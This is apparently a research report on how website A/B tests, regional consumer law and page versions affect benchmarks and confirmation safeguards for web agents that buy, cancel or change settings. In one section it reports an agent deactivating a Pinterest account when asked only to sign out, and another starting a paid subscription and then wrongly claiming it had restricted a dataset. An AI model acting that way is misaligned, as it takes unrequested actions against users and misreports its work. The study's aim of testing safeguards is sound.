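Very few sites, if any, would have been serving that many versions. The list included experiments that had already finished, and others with names such as "delete me". Some entries were not experiments but quick repairs to broken links, which developers made with the tool because it let them change a page without the usual engineering work. Presumably every visitor was supposed to get the repaired link. Experiments also applied to particular addresses and audiences, so one visitor on one page could encounter only some of them. An average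 can also hide big differences between sites. A newspaper that tests a headline for every major story will have a long list, mostly of experiments on the wording of links.

The number of versions of one page is therefore much smaller. If only two of the 15 experiments were live on the page and open to the visitor, there would be about six versions (2.4² = 5.8), and with four there would be about 33. These cases are hypothetical because Reisman did not report how many experiments were active on each page. His count also covers only one company's product and could miss experiments in which a site assigned arms on its own servers, since those might never appear in the script.

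Other figures suggest that few companies experiment heavily. In *An Empirical Meta-analysis of E-commerce A/B Testing Practices*, Miller and Hosanagar studied 2,732 A/B tests that 252 e-commerce companies ran over three years. That is about 11 tests per company, or fewer than four a year, though the companies may have run others outside the dataset. Optimizely, which benefits when companies run more tests, says that a company needed around 200 a year to be in the top tenth of more than 900 companies in 2022. If each test lasted two weeks, a company running 200 a year would have about eight running at once across its whole site.

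### What the experiments changed

Many of the experiments in the Princeton crawl would be harmless to an agent running an errand. For example, at least 17 news sites had tested headlines, and some of the alternatives slanted the story quite differently. That could mislead an agent that summarizes the news, but both headlines lead to the same article.

Shops also experiment close to the point of sale. Miller and Hosanagar found that price promotions worked best early in a visit, while shipping offers worked best on product and checkout pages. So at least some of the 252 companies were changing their checkouts for some customers. The largest effects came from price promotions and from tests on category and product listing pages. An agent comparing products on those pages could see different offers well before checkout.

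Two charities in the Princeton data, charity: water and the Human Rights Campaign, had experiments that changed the amount already filled in on their donation forms. An agent that submitted the form without changing the amount would give a different sum of its user's money depending on which version it was shown.

The website of a popular fitness tracker tested whether a button should read "learn more" or "buy now". Reisman doesn't say where either version led, so "buy now" may only have opened a product page. The experiment included only visitors from six network addresses, which the site had labelled as belonging to people who spent more than $1,000. A tester connecting from any other address would not have entered the experiment, however many fresh browsers and accounts they used.

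## When does a different version change what a click does?

A button's label, such as "buy now" in the fitness tracker's test, does not determine whether pressing it costs money. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023), filed against Amazon over its Prime subscription, describes a "Buy Now" button on Amazon's mobile site that led to the checkout. In another shop, a button with the same label might charge a saved card.

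### Four kinds of difference

Two variants of a page can differ in appearance, path, immediate effect or reversibility.

Appearance covers colour, size, position, layout and wording, as long as the same clicks have the same result. A path difference changes the steps before the user is committed, for example by adding a review page. Immediate effect is what happens as soon as the agent clicks. A variant may charge a saved card at once or preselect a renewal. The prefilled donation amounts that Reisman found are also immediate effects, because they determine how much money leaves the account. Reversibility is what the user can still do afterwards, under the law or the shop's own terms.

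Consider a simple safeguard that waits for a final step labelled "Confirm" and then asks the user. Number the agent's clicks from 1. Let c be the click that commits the user, and s the click before which the agent asks. The user can stop the action only if

s ≤ c

Each kind of difference affects this safeguard in its own way:

| Difference | Invented example | Effect on a safeguard that waits for "Confirm" |
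|---|---|---|
| Appearance | "Confirm" becomes "Place order" | c stays the same, but the agent may not recognize the step |
| Path | The shop drops its review page | c moves from 3 to 1, and the agent never reaches a page where it would ask |
| Immediate effect | "Continue" on the delivery page also starts a paid membership | The agent asks about the order at click 3, but click 2 has already started the membership |
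| Reversibility | The same jacket is returnable in one country and a final sale in another | c and s stay the same, but a miss costs more |

An agent can also ask for approval too early. If it asks at click 1 and the total first appears at click 3, the user has approved a purchase without knowing its price.

A guardrail model of the form f(S, A, R), which rates an action A on a page S, should give the same rating to versions of a site that differ only in appearance. If the versions differ only in whether the click can be reversed, the correct rating changes, even though the page and the click can be identical. A model given only the page can't tell those versions apart unless the page states the terms.

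### The European order button

*Directive 2011/83/EU* (2011) regulates the click that commits a buyer in the European Union. Directly before the consumer orders, the trader must display the main characteristics of the product, the total price and the length of any contract. A button that places the order may carry only the words "order with obligation to pay" or an equally unambiguous phrase. If the trader breaks this rule, the order does not bind the consumer. Traders usually choose a shorter phrase, such as "pay now", according to Lewis Silkin's *CJEU considers what an online order button should tell consumers* (2024). The law firm notes that British regulations contain the same duty.

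The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has interpreted the rule strictly. In *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), it held that only the words on the button itself count, so an explanation elsewhere on the page does not make up for a vague label. In *VT, UR v Conny GmbH* (2024), it extended the rule to orders where the consumer has to pay only if a later condition is met. On that reasoning, the rule presumably covers a free trial that becomes a paid subscription unless the user cancels.

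Europe's labelling rule for order buttons should make a safeguard's work easier there, because an agent that reads button labels gets an explicit warning at the click that places the order. US federal law has no comparable rule for ordinary purchases, so confirmation recall measured on European pages may overstate how well the same agent does on American ones.

But the directive does not require a separate review page. A one-click purchase can comply if the button has the right label and the price and other details are beside it. A safeguard that waits for a review page could fail on a lawful European checkout. When a shop breaks the rule, the user may still have to get a refund from a company that has already charged the card.

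### How long the user can undo a purchase

EU consumers generally have 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase without giving a reason. The period starts on delivery for goods and on the day of the contract for services. The trader must refund the price and the cost of standard delivery, while the buyer usually pays to send the goods back. If the trader never told the buyer about this right, the period runs for up to 12 months longer.

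The exceptions to the EU right of withdrawal include many things people might ask an agent to buy. Buyers can't withdraw from an order for custom-made goods, food that spoils quickly, or hotel rooms, car rental, catering and leisure services booked for a specific date. They also lose the right to withdraw from an order for sealed hygiene products once they open them. An EU shop can therefore use the same checkout to sell a plain watch that the buyer may return and an engraved one that the buyer may not.

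The exception for downloads and other digital content is more awkward. The buyer loses the right to withdraw once the supply begins, provided they agreed to an immediate start and acknowledged losing the right, and the trader confirmed this. A shop might collect the agreement with a checkbox on the order page. An agent could mistake the checkbox for a routine required field, but ticking it helps make the purchase final.

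Reversibility affects how much harm a given miss rate does. Let L(v) be the average loss from an action that the agent takes without asking on variant v, and let p(v) be that variant's share of such actions, whether or not the agent asked. The expected loss per action is

H = Σ p(v) · m(v) · L(v)

Suppose an agent buys a €120 jacket that its user did not want. In the EU, returning it costs €8, and nine users in ten notice in time, so the average loss is 0.9 × €8 + 0.1 × €120 = €19.20. If the jacket is a final sale, the loss is €120. With a miss rate of 5% in both cases, the expected loss per purchase is €0.96 with returns and €6 without them. Reversibility can also change the miss rate, because a purchase that the user can undo for €8 may not count as irreversible.

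US federal law gives no general right to withdraw from an online purchase, so an American buyer mostly depends on the shop's return policy.

De Smedt's *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts* explains that since 19 June 2026, European shops have also had to let consumers withdraw from a contract through the website or app itself. Edwin Coe's *The EU's new withdrawal button* explains the two-step process to British sellers. A button with wording such as "withdraw from contract here" must remain available throughout the withdrawal period. It leads to a form that identifies the consumer and the contract, and the consumer submits the form with a second button, "confirm withdrawal".

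According to Mondaq, the rule also applies to companies outside the EU that target consumers there, so an American shop might show the button to customers in France but not in Ohio. EU countries have also adopted the rule at different speeds. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Consumer Law* reports that Germany passed its law in time for the June date. Belgium had not yet written the rule into national law when Lexgo's *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops* appeared.

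An agent could withdraw from a purchase by mistake, for example by choosing the wrong order. The user could try to order again, but the price might have risen or the product might have sold out. A tester outside the EU, or one using an account with no recent orders, may never see the withdrawal button.

Germany has a separate button for cancelling subscriptions. Unlike withdrawal, which unwinds a contract, cancellation only ends it for the future. Since July 2022, section 312k of the German Civil Code has required companies that sell paid subscriptions to consumers online to provide a cancellation button on the website. The button leads to a page where the customer enters the details and presses a second button, "jetzt kündigen" (cancel now).

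The EU's order-button rule covers passenger transport, including flights, but the 14-day withdrawal right does not. In the United States, a Department of Transportation rule protects passengers only if they book at least seven days before departure. The airline can choose either to let them cancel within 24 hours without penalty or to hold the fare for 24 hours without payment. If it offers cancellation, the agent's click charges the card, but the user can undo the purchase until the next day. The rule binds airlines but not online travel agencies, so the same ticket may be easier to cancel if the agent books it on the airline's own site.

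### Cancelling Amazon Prime in Europe and the United States

For some months in 2022 and 2023, cancelling Amazon Prime worked very differently in the EU and the United States. In July 2022, the European Commission's *Amazon Prime changes its cancellation practices to comply with EU consumer rules* (2022) announced that consumers in the EU and the wider European Economic Area would be able to cancel with two clicks on computers, phones and tablets. Previously, they had to scroll through several pages with distracting information and unclear button labels. Android Central's *Amazon Prime makes it easier for subscribers in Europe to cancel* reported that the American process would not change.

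According to the FTC's complaint, an American on a desktop computer needed at least six clicks, in this order:

1. Prime Central (the membership page)
2. "Manage Membership"
3. "End Membership"
4. "Continue to Cancel"
5. "Continue to Cancel"
6. "End Now"

On a phone, the minimum was eight clicks. Amazon changed the process for at least some subscribers in about April 2023, and the FTC then counted five clicks on a desktop and six on a phone.

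The European and American figures may not be directly comparable, because the FTC counted from Amazon's home page and the Commission did not say where its two clicks began. If we count only from "End Membership", the old American process took four clicks on a desktop, which is still twice the European number.

An agent cancelling Prime in the old American flow could have asked for confirmation at the wrong time. Clicking "End Membership" did not end the membership, but a safeguard that reads labels would probably have asked for confirmation there. The last page offered "End Now", which ended the membership immediately with a partial refund, and "End on [date]", which kept it until the end of the billing period without a refund. A user who had approved "End Membership" three clicks earlier had not chosen between these options. An agent might also have stopped after "End Membership" and reported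 success while Amazon continued to charge the card. A test on the European site might not reveal either problem.

Signing up matters more for irreversible actions, because an agent could join Prime while buying something else. The FTC alleged that Amazon interrupted the checkout with offers of Prime, including one where an orange button started a free trial and a less prominent blue link declined it. According to Wilson Sonsini's *FTC Alleges Amazon Prime Subscription and Cancellation Screens Violate Federal Law*, one sign-up button read "Get FREE Two-Day Delivery with Prime", and shoppers had to scroll down to learn that Prime was a subscription. An agent told to choose the fastest free delivery might well have pressed that button.

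The FTC also stated that the checkout varied with factors such as whether the customer had declined Prime before. So if a tester uses one account for many runs and declines Prime on the first, the later runs may not show what a new customer would see.

These are the FTC's allegations, and the court had decided only some of the issues when the case ended. In September 2025 it ruled that Amazon had collected billing information before disclosing all the material terms. Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) explains that the parties still disputed whether cancellation was "simple", as US law requires, although the court accepted that customers had to reaffirm their choice three times after "End Membership". Amazon then settled for $2.5 billion without admitting or denying the allegations.

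The settlement covers Prime in the United States, according to the *Stipulated Final Order* (2025) from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington. Amazon must offer a clear way to decline, mention Prime on the button that starts the subscription, and use "renews" or a similar word on every sign-up page. Customers must be able to cancel simply, through the same medium they used to join. The order doesn't set a maximum number of clicks. Amazon says its sign-up and cancellation process has met these terms for several years, according to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025).

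Other American subscription sellers don't have to follow the order's wording, but they must still comply with the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires clear disclosure, informed consent and a simple way to stop recurring charges. The FTC adopted a more detailed "click-to-cancel" rule, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025. Proskauer, a law firm, argues that this made little practical difference because the Amazon order achieves many of the same goals. Even if that is true of what the FTC expects from companies, other sellers' pages may not use the word "renews", so a safeguard that learned to look for it on Prime's pages may not work elsewhere.

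### One instruction, four visitors

In a constructed example, a photo-storage service offers a seven-day free trial and is running an A/B test on how customers sign up. Four users each tell their agent to "start the free trial". In the control arm, the "Start free trial" button opens a page of plans with the monthly plan selected. The agent then enters the account and card details, and a third click, on a review page, starts the trial. In the test arm, signed-in customers with a saved card can start the trial with a single button. This arm preselects the yearly plan and shows the terms in small type under the button.

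All four users can cancel during the trial and pay nothing. The service doesn't refund payments unless the law requires it. It has given its European customers the required information about withdrawal.

| User | Region, login and arm | Click that commits the user | How long the user can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Germany, signed out, control arm | Third: "Start trial, then pay €10 a month" | Free for 7 days; most of the first €10 back until day 14 |
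| Ben | Germany, signed in, test arm | First: "Start trial, then pay €96 a year" | Free for 7 days; all but a few euros back until day 14 |
| Carol | United States, signed out, control arm | Third: "Confirm" | Free for 7 days; then $10 is gone, but cancelling stops later charges |
| Dan | United States, signed in, test arm | First: "Start free trial" | Free for 7 days; then $96 is gone |

Both agents pressed a single button and chose the same plan, but Ben, in Germany, can withdraw until a week after the trial ends. If he notices the charge on day 12 and withdraws, he owes at most a share of the yearly price for the 12 days of service, which is about €3. Dan, in the United States, has no such right, so he loses $96 if he notices the charge on the same day.

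A safeguard that waits for a review page asks Anna and Carol in time but never asks Ben or Dan. One that reads the button label would probably also catch Ben's click, because his label includes a price. "Start free trial" is harder to judge because Carol's first click on it only opens the page of plans, while Dan's commits him to $96 unless he cancels within a week. A safeguard that relies on the label must either interrupt Carol unnecessarily or miss Dan's click. To tell the two clicks apart, it has to read the small type or detect that the service already has Dan's card.

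A second model that compares the click with the user's goal might not help Dan either, because he asked for the free trial, even though he never chose a yearly plan. An American tester who never signs in will see only Carol's route, where the safeguard works.

### Which differences a test must include

An evaluation must include the page versions users are likely to meet in which a click has a different immediate effect, and the versions that move or remove the click that commits the user. The tester needs to identify the committing click in each of these versions and run the agent on that version. A score from Carol's version can't predict how well the safeguard will work on Dan's, because the task is different. Versions that add steps but leave the last one unchanged need less attention, but the test should include some of them. As the old Prime flow shows, extra pages can put misleading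 labels before the committing click and make the user's approval come too early to be useful.

The evaluation also has to cover reversibility, though this doesn't always require more runs. If visitors in two countries get the same page, the tester can run the agent once and score the result under each country's rules. But if the safeguard uses the user's location or the terms of sale to decide whether to ask, the tester has to vary that information too. Different products need separate runs if the checkout adds something for them, such as the consent box for a download.

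Testers can sample fewer of the versions that differ only in appearance, because the committing click and the correct response stay the same. They can pick some layouts and colour schemes at random and don't need a separate result for each.

One objection is that a change in appearance can defeat a safeguard just as thoroughly. If the agent recognizes a purchase by the word "Confirm", changing it to "Done" could be as harmful as removing the review page. The Prime case partly supports this objection. The FTC alleged that Amazon often placed the price and renewal terms at the bottom of its mobile pages, where customers had to scroll to see them. An agent that works from screenshots and doesn't scroll would miss those terms, even though the button does the same thing as on a page that shows them at the top. However, the FTC's claims are about people, and experiments are needed to measure how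 strongly agents react to such changes.

The objection is right about some changes in appearance. A safeguard's main evidence is the wording of the committing button and whether the price and terms are on the screen when the agent clicks, so a test should cover these as carefully as differences in path and immediate effect. For colours, spacing, pictures and the order of products, a tester can reasonably start with a small sample and enlarge it if the miss rate varies between the first few designs. Such tests take little work, because a tester can restyle a copy of the checkout without working out again what each button does.

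## Which version of a website do today's evaluations test?

Most published evaluations of web agents run each task on one version of a website. Some testers build a copy of the site, so they know exactly what is on it. Others send the agent to the live site, usually without recording which version it gets. An agent can place orders on a copy because no money changes hands. On a live site, the tester has to pay for the order, stop the agent before it places one, or leave such tasks out. Copies therefore make it easier to count how often an agent fails to ask for confirmation, but they resemble the pages users see less closely than live sites do.

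### Copies of websites

A frozen clone is a copy of a website, fixed in one version. *WebArena* (2023), an early benchmark that uses frozen clones, runs standalone sites built from open-source software that many real sites also use, with data imported from real sites. It avoids the live web because CAPTCHAs (puzzles that block automated visitors), unpredictable content changes, and configuration changes make it harder to compare agents fairly. Feature flags and A/B tests give visitors different configurations, so this design also removes the variation that this report examines.

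The tested version may also be one that no user ever sees, since even a shop that runs the same software as the test site has probably changed its checkout. The result is useful only to the extent that the agent behaves the same way on the copy as on the real page.

*REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025) copies 11 well-known consumer sites, including Amazon, Airbnb, Uber and United Airlines, and provides 112 tasks for them. It keeps every price, stock level, message and date fixed and removes CAPTCHAs. The agent starts logged in, so it sees a signed-in customer's pages, which many tests on live sites never reach.

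Each copy stores its current state in the browser. For tasks that change something, such as booking a flight, the test software compares the state before and after the run, and the agent passes only if every expected change is there. A safeguard tester could use the same record to find the click that placed an order and check whether the agent had asked first. The benchmark's own score doesn't depend on whether the agent asked, so an agent that orders without asking passes, and one that stops to ask and gets no answer fails.

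A tester can change a copied site by adding settings to the web address that starts a run. The same settings always produce the same site, so the tester knows which version each run used. One setting removes the accessibility labels, which could confuse an agent that relies on the accessibility tree. On the copy of Uber, other settings change the delays, errors, prices and discounts, or load data for New York.

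These examples mostly change a site's data and how it responds. The New York data presumably don't include the local consumer law or a different button label. To compare a review page with a one-click purchase, a tester would probably have to build a second checkout.

*Emergence WebVoyager* criticizes mock sites for their limited designs and narrow range of interactions, and cached copies of real sites for restricting where an agent can go. Using a cached copy could hide the mistakes a safeguard should catch. If an agent clicks something the copy doesn't support, nothing happens, and the tester may never learn that the same click would have bought something on the real site.

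### Live websites without an account

*WebVoyager* (2024) tests agents on live websites because earlier tests used simplified simulators or saved snapshots. It has 643 tasks on 15 popular sites. Its agents work without logging in and carry nothing over between sessions, according to *WebSP-Eval* (Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark that builds on WebVoyager's software.

The benchmark has about 43 tasks per site. If a site uses cookies to show a new page to 10% of visitors, the agent would get that page on around four of the 43 tasks. The benchmark therefore samples different versions, but only by accident. The agent sees only one version per task, so if it fails those four tasks, nobody can tell whether the page or the tasks caused the failures.

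Chance also affects comparisons between agents. In this example, two agents that attempt the same task have an 18% chance of getting different pages (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a broader benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live sites, meant to approximate how people really use agents. The leading agents did much worse on it than they had reportedly done on *WebVoyager*. Ramesh and colleagues believe their own later benchmark was the first to test agents on live sites through user accounts. If so, Online-Mind2Web didn't use accounts either.

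With about two tasks per site, an agent has an 81% chance (0.9²) of never seeing a page that a site shows to 10% of its visitors. Across 136 sites, it will still see some of these rarer pages. A broad benchmark can therefore give a reasonable average across websites but very little information about any one of them.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 22 evaluations on these tasks, with 12 models and two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to the browser). GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold completed 42.3% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use completed 40.0%. The difference is seven tasks, and the two agents could easily have received different pages on more than seven. Repeating the tasks would sample more versions of the pages, but one pass cost $171 for the first agent and $1,577 for the second, so ten passes with the second would cost more than $15,000.

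### What a standard procedure fixed

*Emergence WebVoyager* is a revision of the earlier benchmark by people who had audited all 643 tasks. They found 11 problems in how the tasks were worded and how testers ran them. Their version has 535 tasks and makes several changes:

- Each task names the website that the agent must use.
- A script replaces fixed dates with relative ones, such as 20 days from now, so that the agent always has about the same distance to click through a calendar.
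- A person may step in only to solve a CAPTCHA, and the tester may repeat a run only after an external failure such as an outage.
- Two people judge each run against written criteria. They agreed 95.9% of the time.

The paper notes that ESPN may change its layout and hide some sports depending on where the visitor is, that Amazon adapts its language, and that European law can require a cookie notice. Of the 11 earlier evaluations it compares, eight did not report a location, two ran in India, and one ran in the United States. The Indian runs scored 73.2% and 81.2%, and the American run scored 67%, but these runs also used different agents and different ways of judging success, so we can't tell from the scores how much location mattered.

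Even so, the revised procedure only recommends an American IP address. The paper's three usage rules cover CAPTCHAs, retries and genuine errors by the agent, but not the browser profile or whether the agent is logged in. An agent with an American address won't see the European pages, but it could still see many other versions.

A tester may not control the IP address that a website sees. OpenAI says Operator, the agent tested in the study, works through a remote browser. The site would presumably see that browser's address, so using a VPN (a service that routes traffic through another place) on the tester's own laptop might not change what the agent sees.

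Operator completed 68.6% of the revised tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on the original benchmark. It completed every task on Apple's site but only 35% of those on Booking.com. The tasks, the rules for excluding them and possibly the judging all changed between the two results, so comparing them cannot show how much of the gap came from differences between page versions.

The procedure requires a video of every run, which would help a safeguard tester more than most other parts of the procedure. The tester could check whether the agent saw a review page before it bought something, although the video doesn't show which of the site's experiments the agent was in.

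One of the revisions makes the benchmark less useful for testing safeguards. An original task told the agent to "book" a highly rated hotel near the Louvre. The authors think such tasks often meant only that the agent should find one, and the new version says "find". This makes the task clearer and safer to run, but the agent no longer has any reason to approach the click that commits the user to a booking.

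### Live websites with accounts

Ramesh and colleagues tested agents on pages that often require a login. They wrote 138 tasks about privacy and security settings on 28 live sites, such as turning off marketing emails, making a profile private or ending old sessions. They ran 62 of them twice, once starting with the setting on and once with it off, for a total of 200 test cases.

The researchers opened a Google account for an invented person and used it to create accounts on the other sites. They built a browser extension that records a person's clicks as they log in or change a setting. Before each run, a script repeats the recorded clicks, skipping any switch that is already in the right position. The agent then starts work in a copy of the same Chrome profile. Creating a new account for every run would also have given a clean start, but the researchers considered that impractical at this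 scale.

This setup probably kept the page version fairly steady too, because all eight models used the same accounts and copies of the same browser profile. That makes the models easier to compare, but the results for each site then reflect only one random assignment to a page version. Ramesh and colleagues ask other researchers to create their own accounts, so a replication could get different versions of some sites without anyone noticing.

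They also used a modified browser driver and automatic CAPTCHA solvers to avoid bot detection, so the sites were more likely to treat the agents like ordinary visitors.

The paper warns that results may vary by location, because sites adapt their settings and cookie notices to local privacy laws. It does not state which country the agents connected from or discuss A/B tests. During the experiments, Steam renamed a menu item from "Cookies and Browsing" to "Data and Browsing". The researchers treated this as a site update, which is probably right, but a single account cannot be used to distinguish an update for everyone from a staged rollout that has just reached that account.

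The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, completed 84.5% of the cases when the instruction included the setting's location and 82.5% when it didn't. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 63.5% to 53%. Three other models judged the runs by majority vote, and their verdicts matched human labels on 95.5% of a 200-run sample. Newer models have since come out, and Google has withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro.

Toggles, the on-off switches common on settings pages, caused many of the failures. They appeared in 98 of the 200 cases. For four of the eight models, the toggle itself was responsible for a failure in at least 45% of those cases when the instruction gave no directions. Models often flipped a switch that was already in the right position. For half of the models, the 62 tasks with two starting points came out as follows:

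| Model | Solved from both | Solved only from "on" | Solved only from "off" | Solved from neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 | 19 | 8 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 17 | 9 | 16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 25 |

These pairs resemble two arms of an A/B test that differ only in a preselected option. Gemini 2.5 Pro's outcome differed between the two starting points in 27 of the 62 tasks.

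Some of those differences must be due to chance, because each model tried each case only once. When the researchers repeated a harder selection of cases three times, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 90% of them at least once but only 51% all three times. Gemini 2.5 Pro did considerably better when the setting was initially on, which suggests that the starting point mattered for it. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better when it was initially off, but those differences could easily be noise.

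The layout may also matter. The benchmark counts Reddit and its older interface as separate sites. Without directions, GPT-5 mini solved all ten cases on the current site but only two of eight on the old one. The two sites had different tasks, which could also explain the gap, so the comparison would be worth repeating with the same tasks on both.

### The agent that deactivated an account

In the most worrying run, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to sign out of a Pinterest account without telling it where to look. After several steps, it reached the account management page but still hadn't found the sign-out option. It then found a section on deactivation and deletion at the bottom of the page, reasoned that deactivating the account would also sign the user out, and went ahead with deactivating it.

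Deactivation is milder than deletion, and a user might be able to restore the account, but the user had asked for neither. The page's layout also contributed to the mistake, since the agent chose deactivation only because it couldn't find a way to sign out. A version with a "Sign out" button on the same page might have prevented this. A single run can't show how often the mistake would happen on either version.

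The agent had no confirmation safeguard, so the run doesn't show that one failed, either. The researchers gave it eleven possible actions, including clicking, typing, scrolling and giving a final answer, but none let it ask the user a question and then continue. An agent trained to ask before it deactivates an account might have stopped before the last click.

Gemma 3 27B, a weaker model, came close to making a purchase when the researchers asked it to restrict access to a dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. It clicked the wrong button, began to sign up for a paid subscription, and reported that it had restricted the dataset by doing so. The run ended before the payment page loaded.

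The test software can also take a committing step that the model did not choose. In *WebVoyager*, the typing command also pressed Enter. Ramesh and colleagues removed the automatic Enter because it could submit a form by accident. On a page where Enter submits an order, a tester might otherwise count the software's mistake as the agent's failure.

### Developers' confirmation scores

In January 2025, OpenAI tested whether its web agent, Operator, asked users for confirmation before taking risky actions. The company reported an average confirmation recall of 92% on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. It also estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%.

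In July 2025, OpenAI reported an overall recall of 91.0% for ChatGPT agent. Among critical actions, recall was 100.0% for financial transactions and permission changes (such as who may open a shared document), and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. Two versions of Operator had overall recalls of 90.8% and 92.1%.

OpenAI says that 91.0% understates the agent's recall, because in a large fraction of the apparent failures the agent had asked but the evaluation counted a miss. If this were true of half of the failures, the real recall would be 95.5%. OpenAI doesn't give a corrected figure alongside the score, and a correction would not show whether the test pages resembled those that users see.

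The part of the card that presents these scores omits the websites' names, the region, and the type of account. It also omits whether the sites were live or copies, and whether the agent met more than one version of any page. OpenAI may have varied all of these, but a reader can't tell which pages the 91.0% applies to.

OpenAI's security testing for Operator shows why a company might prefer to test on copies of websites. OpenAI recruited outside testers in twenty countries to look for ways around the safeguards, and advised them to avoid tasks that could cause real harm. Some built mock websites, databases and emails instead. OpenAI acknowledged that the findings might therefore miss the worst real-world risks. This testing was separate from the confirmation score, so the testers' locations don't show that the score covers twenty countries.

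The 2025 scores are also specific to the products tested. OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 models, which get their confirmation policy from the system message, could score differently even on identical pages.

The score of 100.0% for financial transactions is encouraging, but its usefulness depends on which pages were tested. Suppose the tested pages represent the versions that 90% of users see, and the agent really never misses a confirmation on them. If nobody has tested the versions that the other 10% see, the miss rate across all users could be anywhere from 0% to 10%.

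## Do agents and their safeguards behave differently across versions?

A web agent can do much better on one version of a page than on another, even when the task is the same. Researchers have shown this by building websites and apps, changing something in them and running the same agents again. Most of these experiments measured whether the agent finished its task. One also counted harmful clicks, which are closer to what a safeguard has to prevent. None measured whether an agent that should ask for confirmation does so on every version.

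### The same tasks in eight versions

In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) built six small apps: a to-do list, a calendar, a messenger, a map, a shop and a code editor. A settings file controls each app's colours, fonts and text, so a researcher can make a new version without changing its code. The fifteen tasks are simple, such as adding milk to the to-do list, forwarding a message or emptying the shopping cart. The test software compares the app's complete state with the intended one, and the agent succeeds only if they match. An agent that sends the right message but also deletes a calendar event therefore fails.

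The researchers ran the tasks in eight versions:

- the default design
- a dark theme, a black-and-white theme and a hard-to-read script font
- long descriptions, misleading descriptions and adversarial text, such as a banner stating that the task is already complete
- a German translation

In one study, seven agents were tested in more than 10,000 runs. Excluding tasks it failed in every version, Kimi-VL, a small open model, completed 63% of tasks in the version where it did best and 4% in the version where it did worst. Over all fifteen tasks, its success rate ranged from 29% with the black-and-white theme to 2% in German or with adversarial text.

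The averages of stronger models changed less. Claude 4 Sonnet's ranged from 69% to 82%, and GPT-4o's from 78% to 84%. Results on single tasks could still vary widely. Ullrich and colleagues report that Claude's success at sending a message ranged from 20% to 75%, but their detailed results for forwarding a message, apparently the same task, range from 20% in the dark theme to 100% with long descriptions.

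These single-task figures probably come from few attempts. Claude's 22.22% in the default version requires nine attempts or a multiple of nine, and the 20% and 75% rates could be one success in five attempts and three in four. If so, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide in the same direction about one time in six, even if the version made no difference. Comparing the highest and lowest of eight versions makes a chance gap even more likely.

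The results of UI-TARS, an agent that works only from screenshots, are less likely to be due to chance. Its average over all tasks was 41% in the default version and 5% in the dark theme. In the dark theme, it opened an app unrelated to the task in half of its runs, compared with 5% in the default version. It also more often got stuck repeating the same actions.

The effect of the dark theme on UI-TARS also depended on screen size. At 1920 × 1080 pixels, the agent had a success rate of 69% in the default design and 6% in the dark theme. At 1280 × 720 pixels, the rates were 63% and 61%. A tester who used only the smaller screen would have concluded that dark themes hardly affect this agent.

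No single version was the hardest for every agent, so a tester can't use one version as the worst case for all of them. The German translation cut Kimi-VL's average from 21% to 2% but raised Claude's from 75% to 82%. Qwen2.5-VL, another open model, opened the requested page in 6% of attempts with the default design, but in every attempt when the apps contained misleading descriptions. A developer who replaces the model in a product may have to retest the versions, because the new model may have trouble with different ones.

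### Variation within one version and across versions

To compare the model's randomness with the effect of the version, Ullrich and colleagues scored each success as 1 and each failure as 0. They calculated the standard deviation of these scores for each task, both among runs on one version and among runs on all versions combined.

Suppose an agent adds a calendar event in all four attempts with a light theme and in none of four attempts with a dark theme. The standard deviation is zero within each theme, because all four attempts had the same result, but it is 0.5 across all eight attempts, the highest possible value. Someone who tested only the light theme would call the agent perfectly reliable, even though it failed every attempt with the dark theme.

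For Qwen2.5-VL, Kimi-VL and UI-TARS, the standard deviation across versions was more than twice that within a single version. The other agents' results also varied more across versions, but by a smaller factor. Repeating a test on only one version therefore makes an agent look more reliable than it is.

The comparison gives all eight versions equal weight. Users would presumably see a dark theme far more often than a banner with false information about the task, so the combined standard deviation doesn't estimate the variation they would experience. A tester would have to weight each version by its share of users, p(v), to estimate that.

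### Why average scores can stay stable

In *OpenApps*, the average success rates of Claude and GPT-4o were fairly stable across versions, but their success at forwarding a message varied more. Scores in *PersonaTrail* were also steady, with a standard deviation of at most 1.4 percentage points between live runs, but success on individual tasks could similarly have varied more.

The tasks in *PersonaTrail* cover 317 websites. Suppose one site in ten is testing a new page on 10% of its visitors, and the new page cuts the agent's success rate from 50% to zero. If the agent visits every site as a new user, its average score falls by only half a percentage point (10% × 10% × 50 points). That loss would not stand out from the usual variation between runs, even though the agent would fail every task on the new pages.

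Even repeated test rounds may miss a page that a site shows to only some visitors. If 10% of visitors get the page, three rounds with a new identity each time have a 27% chance of encountering it at least once. With sticky assignment, where the site always shows an account the same version, three rounds on the same account have only a 10% chance.

The benchmark also removes some of the tasks on which page versions would matter most. Before each round, software replays the recorded clicks for every task. If the replay fails, a language model checks whether the agent could still complete the task by another route, and the task is removed if it fails that check too. The sites had already been limited to those that an automated browser could navigate reliably without being stopped by CAPTCHAs or login pages.

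Both steps make sense for a benchmark that compares agents over time, because an impossible task can't be used to compare them. But the steps also remove evidence that would be useful to a safeguard tester. If the software receives a page version that blocks the task, the task disappears from the results and nobody sees how an agent would have behaved there. The selection probably also leaves out many pages that require a login, where saved cards and one-click purchases are most common.

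### Changing one control at a time

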